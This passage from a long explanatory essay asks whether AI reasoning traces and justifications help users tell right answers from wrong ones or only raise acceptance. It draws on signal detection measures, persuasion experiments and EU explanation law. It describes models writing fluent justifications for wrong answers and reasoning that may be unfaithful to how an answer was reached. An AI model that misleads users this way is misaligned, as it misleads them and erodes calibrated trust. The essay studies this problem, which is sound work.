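# Does an AI's stated reasoning help users judge its answers, or just persuade them?

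## What stated reasoning is and how calibrated trust is measured

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, usually give reasons with their answers. A person who cannot work out the answer alone often has little else to judge it by. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Before today's chatbots existed, XAI researchers were asking whether such reasons help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or lead people to accept more answers of both kinds. An experiment's findings depend on which kind of reasons people see and what the researcher measures.

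### One question, several kinds of reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave DeepSeek R1 a four-option question from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. R1 is a language model that writes a long intermediate text before it answers. The task was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 chose option A, π²/4 − 2, which is correct. The researchers then showed its answer to high school graduates, who had to judge whether it was right.

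One group saw only the question and the answer. Anyone in that group who had forgotten how to integrate could guess or rely on their general opinion of AI systems.

Another group also saw a *justification*, an argument that the answer is right. In this case, it takes a few lines to pair each x with −x, which eliminates the factor 1 + eˣ, and integrate the rest by parts to get π²/4 − 2. The mathematics is valid, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had answered, under an instruction to explain why the predicted answer is correct. V3 received the same instruction when R1's answer was wrong.

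Other participants saw the *reasoning trace*, also known as the chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. The trace for this question is much longer than the justification and a good deal messier. R1 first put down a standard identity for integrals of this shape with a question mark after it, broke off with "But wait", derived the identity again from scratch, did the integration, compared the result with the four options, and added some lines on how to format the reply. There was also a *reasoning summary*, a shortened and rewritten version of the trace, which is what commercial products usually show. GPT-4o-mini, a third model, condensed the trace to fewer than 250 words, and in doing so it reduced the whole integration by parts to the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". A reader of the summary who wants to check the number has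 to do the calculus alone. (A last group saw a justification with two halves, one for the answer and one against it.)

*Stated reasoning* covers all of these and means any text that an AI shows as the grounds or the steps for its answer. Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it describes what actually led the model to the answer. Reasoning can be sound without being faithful, as V3's justification is. V3 had no part in producing the answer, so its text cannot describe how R1 reached it, but a reader who follows the algebra line by line will learn that option A is right.

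### Trust and reliance

Finding out how stated reasoning affects people requires observing what they do as well as asking how much they trust the system. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) explains why by distinguishing trust from reliance. It uses a definition from the automation researchers Lee and See, who treat *trust* as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent will help with their goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. *Reliance* is what the person then does with the advice, which researchers have to observe because a questionnaire can measure only the attitude.

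Researchers have often used the word "trust" for both. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of two experiments from 2019 that set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to pick out fake hotel reviews and measured trust as the percentage of cases in which participants followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. The first experiment found that explanations increased trust and the second found no effect, but these results don't contradict each other because the experiments measured different things.

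How much people say they trust a system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and others (2003) whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task all affect whether people act on their trust. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports the same discrepancy across several studies, and notes that self-reported trust is still the most common measure. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) favours measuring reliance but also supports using questionnaires, for the sensible reason that nobody would want an explanation that made people rely on a system they felt they could not trust.

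Even if everybody's trust ratings predicted their behaviour perfectly, a rise in the average rating would not show whether reasoning helps users find the right answers or merely persuades them. Users whom it helps will do better with the system and probably report more trust in it, but users whom it merely persuades will report more trust too. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to look at right and wrong answers separately.

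### The two-by-two table

Each time a user judges an answer there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer is right** | correct acceptance (share *H*) | underreliance (share 1 − *H*) |
| **AI's answer is wrong** | overreliance (share *F*) | correct rejection (share 1 − *F*) |

*H* is the share of right answers that the user accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong answers they accept. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer. Ideally, *H* would be 100% and *F* would be zero.

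*H* and *F* stand for "hits" and "false alarms", terms from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. Following that work, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treated taking AI advice as a task of detecting which advice is correct. The theory is useful because it separates two things that *H* and *F* mix together: how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones, and how readily the user accepts answers of any kind.

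Suppose each answer, with any reasoning attached, gives the user an impression of soundness that can be placed on a scale. Right answers seem somewhat sounder on average, but impressions vary, so many wrong answers seem sounder than many right ones. The user accepts any answer above a certain cut-off. If the impressions of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and the curves have equal width, *H* and *F* are enough to calculate how far apart the curves are and where the cut-off is.

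The tool for this is the function z, which turns a share into a distance. z(*p*) is the point on a bell curve below which a share *p* of the curve lies, and one counts it in standard deviations (the usual unit of scatter) from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are then

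d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

These formulas follow from setting the centre of the wrong-answer curve at 0, the centre of the right-answer curve at d', and the cut-off at *t*. The share of wrong answers above the cut-off is *F*, so z(*F*) = −*t*. The share of right answers above it is *H*, so z(*H*) = d' − *t*. Subtracting z(*F*) from z(*H*) gives d'. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives *t* − d'/2, which is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the two centres.

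The quantity d' measures *discrimination*. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes this as the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, so an observer with a d' of zero cannot tell signal from noise. The other quantity, c, measures the *acceptance threshold*. A user with a c of zero leans neither way, a user with a negative c tends to accept, and a user with a positive c tends to reject. If stated reasoning helps people judge answers, d' should go up when they see it. If it has only *persuasive force*, raising acceptance whether or not the answer is right, c should go down while d' stays the same.

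Studies count reliance differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because someone who already agreed shows no reliance by agreeing again. In the ten datasets they analysed, people who disagreed with the AI and saw no explanation switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The formulas give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63 for those averages, which means people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and reluctant to change their minds. This way of counting requires a first answer from the person. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected one. Palod and colleagues asked for one only from participants who claimed to know the solution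 at once, and they counted every answer shown. A user who often agrees with the AI from the start will have a much higher *H* by Palod's count than by Berger's.

### Calibration is something else

*Calibrated trust* means confidence in answers that matches how often they are right. If a user says "70% sure" about a hundred answers and seventy of them are right, the user is calibrated at that level. Writers sometimes confuse calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but a person can have either without the other.

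If an AI is right half the time and a user reports 50% confidence in every answer, the user is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to accept. A user who reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one is badly overconfident about the wrong answers, yet anyone who knew this pattern could use the reported confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones without error.

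In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), cited by Palod and colleagues, people saw the AI's confidence score beside its prediction. The scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people still could not tell right from wrong among answers with the same score. A score of 70% means that three in ten such answers are wrong. To reject those three, users need more information about each answer, and stated reasoning is the most obvious place to look for it.

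### What the AI's own accuracy does to the results

An invented example shows how the measures behave. A user who sees only the answers accepts 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With reasoning that only persuades, the user accepts 80% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones. With reasoning that informs, the user accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The last two columns show how many of 100 answers the user judges correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

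| The user sees | *H* | *F* | d' | c | Correct judgments, AI right 50% of the time | Correct judgments, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Reasoning that only persuades | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 58.5 | 75.7 |
| Reasoning that informs | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

In the second row d' has not moved. The user sees no better than before which answers are right, and has merely lowered the bar. (Simple subtraction would mislead here: the gap between *H* and *F* shrinks from 20 points to 17, which looks like a loss of discrimination. On the bell-curve picture it is what one gets by sliding the cut-off along two curves that stay put. The verdict does depend on that picture being roughly true.)

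When the AI is right half the time, persuasion does slight harm, because the user accepts ten more right answers per hundred but also eleven or twelve more wrong ones. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the same change adds almost sixteen correct judgments per hundred, because ninety of the answers are right and only ten are wrong. In general, a lower threshold helps when the AI's accuracy times the rise in *H* exceeds its error rate times the rise in *F*. For this user, that happens when accuracy is above about 53%, as it normally will be for a useful AI system.

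The persuasive reasoning makes people defer to the AI, which raises their accuracy when the AI is good. A researcher who tested it with a good AI and measured only accuracy would therefore wrongly report that it helps people judge. In the extreme case, a user who accepts everything from the 90% system makes 90 correct judgments in 100, compared with 80 for the well-informed user in the table. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes how the accuracy of people's decisions converges on the AI's own as the share of recommendations they follow nears 100%.

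The informed user could do better by lowering the threshold as well. With a d' of 1.68, the best cut-off for an AI of this quality would accept about 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, giving about 92 correct judgments, only two more than accepting every answer. When an AI is very accurate, even a user who is good at spotting errors gains few correct judgments. But that user still rejects about a third of the wrong answers, and in medicine or law those may be the cases that matter.

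This also happens in real data. In the hotel-review task that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the machine was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, barely better than chance. People were poor at telling the machine's good advice from its bad advice, and they also took too little of it. They would have done better by accepting more of it, even without getting any better at telling the two apart. Yet accuracy is still the usual measure. Sixteen of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report the accuracy of final decisions, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) complain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the literature often conflates how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

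It is debatable whether accepting a wrong answer should always count as "overreliance", since it is not obviously a mistake when the system is usually right and the user has no sign that this answer is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the AI and the human each are to be right in any given kind of case and always follows the one more likely to be right. The paper calculates the best score this ideal could reach, and the best it could reach if it had to side with the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the AI and human disagreed. The difference between these two scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the second score and the person's actual score is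 the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The paper expresses both losses as fractions of what the ideal gains over always following either the AI or the human, whichever scores better.

Guo and colleagues add in a footnote that explanations would make no difference to the ideal decision-maker, because an explanation carries only part of the information in the question and the answer, which the ideal decision-maker already has in full. If explanations inform real readers, it is because those readers can't work out everything that follows from what they are given. Few people can see the value of the integral above just by looking at it, for example, and a written derivation does part of the calculation for them.

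Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% by having each participant judge four right answers and four wrong ones. They point out that with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust every answer are right most of the time, so every kind of explanation appears to work. Even at 50%, participants in two conditions were equally accurate with different combinations of *H* and *F*. But a good system is right far more than half the time, and the measured *H* and *F* apply to such a system only if people keep the same threshold for accepting its answers. They may well lower it once they notice how often the system is right. Four right answers per person are also too few to calculate an individual d', because someone who accepts all four has an *H* of 100%, and z of that is infinite, so researchers have to pool the participants' responses.

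*False trust*, the measure that gives their paper its title, also depends on the AI's accuracy, not only on the user. They define it as the share of the answers a user judged correct that are in fact wrong, whereas *F* is a share of the wrong answers. Users need to know their false trust to judge how far they can depend on the answers they have accepted. The persuaded user in the table would have a false trust of 44% with the AI that is right half the time and 8% with the one that is right nine times in ten.

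## The view that reasons let users judge an answer

People who want AI systems to show their reasons usually think that a user who can't tell from an answer alone whether it is right may be able to tell from the reasoning, because a wrong answer normally needs a wrong step that a reader can catch. On this view, reasons give the user information about each particular answer that a general opinion of the system can't provide.

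### Checking is easier than solving

If a user asks an AI whether 8,633 is prime and it answers only "no", the user must either trust it or check by hand, dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up the list of primes. The first that divides 8,633 exactly is the twenty-fourth, 89. If the AI instead answers "no, because 89 × 97 = 8,633", the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication, however unreliable the AI may be in general.

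Reasons can expose a wrong answer in the same way. Suppose a driver travels 120 km to a town at 60 km/h and returns along the same road at 40 km/h, and a user asks for the average speed of the whole trip. The AI answers 50 km/h, which looks plausible, but then it adds, "The driver spent the same time at each speed, so the average is (60 + 40) / 2 = 50." The user can see that this reason is wrong, because the driver covered the same distance at each speed. The slower leg took longer, so the average must be below 50. The user can reject the answer without working out that it should be 48.

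A sound derivation proves its answer, but a faulty one can still reach the right answer because two errors can cancel out. The reader in the driving example could draw a conclusion about the answer only because correcting the error moved the result in a known direction. So besides its assumption about readers, the argument from easy checking must assume that visible errors turn up more often in an AI's reasoning for wrong answers than in its reasoning for right ones.

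### Accepting a claim from a source one does not trust

The same idea has a basis in psychology. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. Listeners want to learn something true and relevant, but speakers want to have some effect on listeners, and a falsehood sometimes achieves that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. People still communicate constantly, which suggests that listeners filter what they hear reasonably well. Vigilance is compatible with trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide partly because everyone is watching the people around them a little.

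Some psychologists think people automatically accept what they hear and only afterwards reject some of it. In an experiment by Gilbert and others (1990), participants read supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants whom the researchers distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. When Hasson and others (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

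Vigilance can concern the source (is this speaker competent and honest?) or the content. A logical proof is believable even from a known liar, but most claims are not proofs, and for these the listener relies on coherence. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, which exposes any conflict with them. A speaker whom the listener doesn't fully trust can use this to be convincing. In the paper's example, Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve has one, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply tells him so. Instead, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept that, and his own sense of what follows from it makes the girlfriend seem more likely.

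Andy may still have taken Barbara's word for the visits. Arguments therefore reduce how much a listener has to trust the speaker, but seldom to zero. People reading an AI's reasoning are often in the same position. They can judge whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts, but they rely on the AI for those facts.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose an *argumentative theory*, on which reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others gave them. This differs from the usual assumption that people reason to improve their own beliefs and decisions. It would explain why people are so one-sided when they argue for their own opinions, since someone trying to convince others has little use for counterarguments. The theory also predicts that people should be good at evaluating the arguments they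 receive, which would support the view that reasons let users judge an answer.

Their review cites a classic experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1979) in which students heard arguments for making all final-year undergraduates take a comprehensive exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students had to. Among students whom the exam would affect, the strong arguments were far more influential than the weak ones. Other experiments in the review found that people can generally recognise fallacies and respond to how bad each one is. For instance, a slippery-slope argument convinces them more when the first step really would make the later ones likely.

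The Wason selection task is a logic puzzle. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7. About 10% of people get this kind of puzzle right alone, but in one experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, 80% did when they worked in groups. The explanation is easy to follow once somebody offers it: a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could.

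The others probably did not just defer to whoever seemed cleverest. In the transcripts, most participants changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Deferring to the cleverest person would not have worked very well anyway, because general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task. And in studies of group problem-solving more broadly, groups sometimes reach the right answer even though no member had it at the start.

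This is good evidence that people can judge arguments, but it doesn't fully show that they can use arguments to judge AI answers. Petty and Cacioppo varied the quality of the arguments for the same conclusion. Readers can use arguments to tell right answers from wrong ones only if the right answers come with better arguments, and a fluent model told to defend a wrong answer can produce a much better argument than the graduate student's remark. Opponents of the view add that even poor reasons persuade. Members of the groups could also object and get a reply, which the reader of a finished justification can't do. Sperber and colleagues themselves warn that one-sided reasoning becomes hazardous when nobody with a different opinion is there to correct it. They also describe several of their assumptions as rather speculative.

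### What a bare answer leaves the user

If a system is right 90% of the time but gives no reasons, a user who knows nothing about the subject can't tell the ten wrong answers in a hundred from the ninety right ones. Whether she accepts everything, rejects everything or picks at random, she will accept about the same share of right answers as of wrong ones, so her d' is zero. Vigilance towards the source doesn't help, because she can use it only to decide how far to trust the system overall. Advocates of showing reasons conclude that without them she can only accept all the system's answers or reject them all.

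Real users usually know more than that. The people in Berger's datasets could tell right advice from wrong to some extent without any explanation, because they could compare it with what they already knew. Deference can also be reasonable. Thomas Reid held that people are entitled to believe what others tell them, though John Locke had thought that other people's opinions, even true ones, make us "not one jot the more knowing". Tyler Burge, a modern philosopher in Reid's tradition, holds that one may accept an intelligible claim unless there are stronger reasons against it. Sperber and colleagues object that a person who trusts by default can't notice such reasons without already being vigilant.

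Deferring to a system this accurate can also produce more correct judgments than reading its reasoning carefully. The argument for reading the reasons is stronger when a person cares about one particular answer. A machine's average accuracy is little comfort to someone it has refused a loan. She wants to know whether her case is one of the mistakes, and European law supports her in this.

### Legal rights to an explanation

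The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may still make them in some cases, such as when the person has consented. Article 22 then lets that person ask for a human to step in, give their own point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this information must contain.

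A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When CK tried to find out why, the agency gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information indicated that her credit standing was very good, so the stated reasoning contradicted the decision.

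An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to CK on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the rest. The Court of Justice of the European Union asked for something easier to read. The agency must give a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

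The judgment links this to the right to contest a decision, since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot challenge it effectively. It assumes that a reader without technical training can follow a plain account and compare it with the facts of her own life. This is reasonable for CK, who knows better than any credit agency whether her recorded address is out of date, but it is harder to see how she could check the rest of the account. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal duty, but a concise account may leave out what she would need to test whether it is faithful, as the summary of the integral in Palod's experiment left out the calculus.

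The GDPR right covers decisions made by machines alone, although the Court has read this broadly. In an earlier case on credit scores, it held that an automated score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is broader, covering decisions that an organisation bases on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as education, employment and migration. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law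 doesn't already provide it.

The right in Article 86 probably has little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the amendments of July 2026 postponed those rules to the December 2027 date. Even then, the Act will cover older high-risk systems only if their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

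Article 86 requires less explanation of the AI system itself than the GDPR does. An employer who rejects an applicant must say what part the AI's ranking played, but isn't expressly required to explain how the system produced the ranking. The rule is based on the assumption that an applicant who knows the main grounds for the decision can decide whether to object. An explanation that made a bad decision sound reasonable would discourage her from objecting.

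### What developers ask of their models

Neither law gives someone who asks a chatbot about an integral a right to its reasons. For ordinary answers, the developers' own published rules matter more. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them in its 2025 versions to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking makes sense only if users rely less on hedged answers. The Model Spec also forbids models to steer users towards the models' own agenda by manipulating them or concealing relevant facts. But it doesn't give users a right to the reasoning trace, which OpenAI may hide or show only as a summary.

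Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version of January 2026, comes closer to stating the view itself. It asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases count as manipulation. Claude should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves and reach their own conclusions. Its reasoning before an answer may be exploratory, but it should reflect the true reasoning behind what Claude then does, which is a demand for faithfulness. (Whether models meet that demand is a separate question.)

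The constitution's distinction between argument and manipulation assumes that readers judge an argument for themselves and can reject a bad one. A model that sincerely offers a plausible argument for a wrong answer does not break the rules against manipulation. Only good judgment can then prevent the reader from accepting the error.

### What the view predicts

If readers do catch errors, stated reasoning should raise d'. The invented user from earlier accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when she sees no reasons. If reasoning lets her find a false step in half of the wrong answers she would have accepted, and changes nothing else, *F* falls to 20%, d' rises from 0.51 to about 1.09, and c rises from 0 to about 0.29 because she now accepts fewer answers overall. If sound derivations also convince her of half the right answers she would have rejected, *H* rises to 80% and d' to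 1.68, which makes her the informed user of the earlier table.

A fall in *F* would be the clearest sign that reasons work this way, but a small rise can also be consistent with the view. If reasoning led the same user to accept 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, she would accept more errors than before, but her d' would still rise to about 1.41. A rise in both *H* and *F* that left d' at 0.51 would count against the view.

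## The view that reasons persuade whether or not they are good

When people who see an AI's reasons accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, the reasons may have made every answer look better. On this view, readers mostly respond to whether an answer comes with reasons, how long and fluent those reasons are, or who gives them. They seldom test whether the reasons are good, because that takes effort and often knowledge they don't have. Most of the evidence comes from older experiments in which people tried to persuade other people.

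### Two routes to agreement

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the *central route*, people think through the arguments, while on the *peripheral route* they rely on other cues, such as the speaker's standing. In the experiment, students received strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final-year exam, attributed either to a national commission on higher education or to a class at a local high school. Students who expected to sit the exam were persuaded mainly by the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it would start after they had left were persuaded mainly by the source.

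Advertising works in a similar way. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement. The quality of its arguments mattered more to students with a reason to care about the product, while whether its endorsers were sports stars or ordinary citizens mattered more to the others.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken calls the two kinds of thinking *systematic* and *heuristic*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), she had students read a message containing either six arguments or two, from a likable or an unlikable writer. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. The writer's likability affected only the students who expected to discuss something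 else.

The length of a message can also persuade people. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more when given nine arguments than when given three. Judging an argument's quality often takes careful reading, so quality should have little effect on such people.

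Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) say that people think systematically only when they have the knowledge and time to do so and want to. People who consult an AI system often lack the knowledge or time, which is why they asked. Palod and colleagues paid their participants 25 cents for each correct judgment, but payment doesn't enable someone who has forgotten integration by parts to check R1's calculus. That person can still see that the reasoning trace is long, is full of mathematics and ends in a definite answer.

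Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, deny that there are two processes. They argue that people use both cues and arguments as evidence for a conclusion, and that "she is an expert, and experts are usually right" is an inference like any other. The number of arguments does seem to fit both routes, since it influenced involved readers in Chaiken's experiment and uninvolved readers in Petty and Cacioppo's. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, a user who relies on an AI's reputation is reasoning well. But the AI's reputation is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't help the user tell which answers are right.

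### Borrowed credibility

Readers may believe a claim more than its content justifies because of who makes it, a transfer of credibility through *status*. They may also take the presence of reasons as a sign that the speaker is competent, a transfer through *explanation*.

A source's credibility can influence even careful readers. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran gave people a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, only the source's credibility mattered. When it seemed important, people relied on the message if it clearly contradicted what they expected from such a source. But if the message was ambiguous, credibility influenced them again, partly by biasing what they thought of the content. An AI's argument on an unfamiliar subject is probably ambiguous to most readers,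 who can find something sensible in it if they expect to.

When a person explains an answer, listeners usually have more reason to trust it. Good reasons are hard to produce without knowledge, so listeners can treat them as evidence of knowledge without checking every step. A witness who can't say how he knows something probably doesn't know it, and someone who has never learned calculus will struggle to write a page of it. This inference is much less reliable with language models. DeepSeek V3 wrote justifications for both right and wrong answers from R1, so the existence of a justification was no evidence that the answer was right. A reader used to dealing with people might still treat it as evidence.

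### Empty reasons at the photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the copying machine in a New York university library and asked to go first, giving no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

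| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and her co-authors explain this with a *script*, a habitual sequence that people follow without attending to the details. In this script, someone asks a favour and gives a reason, and the other person agrees. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to start thinking once agreeing took some effort.

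They also posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory. The doctors returned it 55% of the time when the covering letter had a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, and 32% of the time when it mixed the forms, such as a curt demand with a signature. The pattern was reversed in the other group, who returned it 20% of the time with a familiar letter and 37% with a mixed one. The researchers suggested afterwards that different people have different scripts, which is plausible but could explain almost any result.

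The photocopier result is weaker than its fame suggests. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed it in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). Across small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. Agreement was therefore 12.5 points higher with an empty reason than with none, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 11. For small favours alone, the difference was 33 points with a standard error of 14, but each group had only 15 people, of whom 14 agreed when given an empty reason and 9 when given none.

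In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes tried to reproduce the effect with somewhat different wording. People at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result either. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much more modest claim than the popular version, in which the word "because" is enough to persuade people.

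Granting a favour is also different from believing a claim. Someone who lets a stranger copy five pages may just be responding to a polite tone, and the decision can't be right or wrong as an answer can. The experiment supports the idea that people sometimes react to the form of a reason when little is at stake. Little is at stake in many questions to a chatbot, but a question about a medicine or a contract is closer to the large favour.

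### Irrelevant science and obscure experts

Weisberg and others (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether irrelevant detail makes explanations more satisfying. People read descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the phenomenon. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the logic. On a scale from −3 to +3, 81 people without training in the field rated good explanations 0.86 on average and bad ones −0.73. With the neuroscience added, good explanations scored 0.90 and bad ones 0.16.

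The irrelevant material therefore barely changed ratings of the good explanations but raised ratings of the bad ones, narrowing the gap between them from 1.59 points to 0.74. If readers had simply become more generous, both scores should have risen. Students on an introductory neuroscience course showed the same effect, but experts did not. The finding has held up better than the photocopier result. Later experiments reproduced it, and Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar effect in other sciences when explanations mentioned irrelevant facts from a more fundamental science. These experiments measured satisfaction with explanations of known facts, and participants did not have to decide whether an answer was true.

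In the Doctor Fox lecture, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) combined status with the appearance of explanation. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox with impressive credentials, and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in the education of doctors. They coached him to use double talk, invented words and contradictory statements, and to speak with warmth and humour. The 55 listeners, three groups of professionals in mental health and education, gave mostly favourable ratings. With no genuine lecture for comparison, the experiment could not show whether the credentials, the charm or the apparent content impressed them. Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to students and again got favourable ratings. The students enjoyed the lecture, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned much from it.

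Dan Sperber, a proponent of epistemic vigilance, describes in *The Guru Effect* (2010) how obscurity can add to a speaker's authority. Readers who trust an author assume that a difficult passage is worth the effort and look for an interpretation that would justify their trust. If they can't find one, they may conclude that the thought is too deep for them. The author then seems even more authoritative, and they read the next obscure passage even more generously. Admirers who discuss the work among themselves strengthen the effect, since each takes the others' respect as further evidence.

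Each step is fairly reasonable, because physicists and mathematicians do write true things that most people can't follow. Sperber's essay uses human thinkers as its examples and reports no experiment, but the same might happen with a reasoning trace. A user who believes an AI is brilliant could take a page of incomprehensible mathematics as further proof of brilliance when it is only muddled.

### Empty explanations from software

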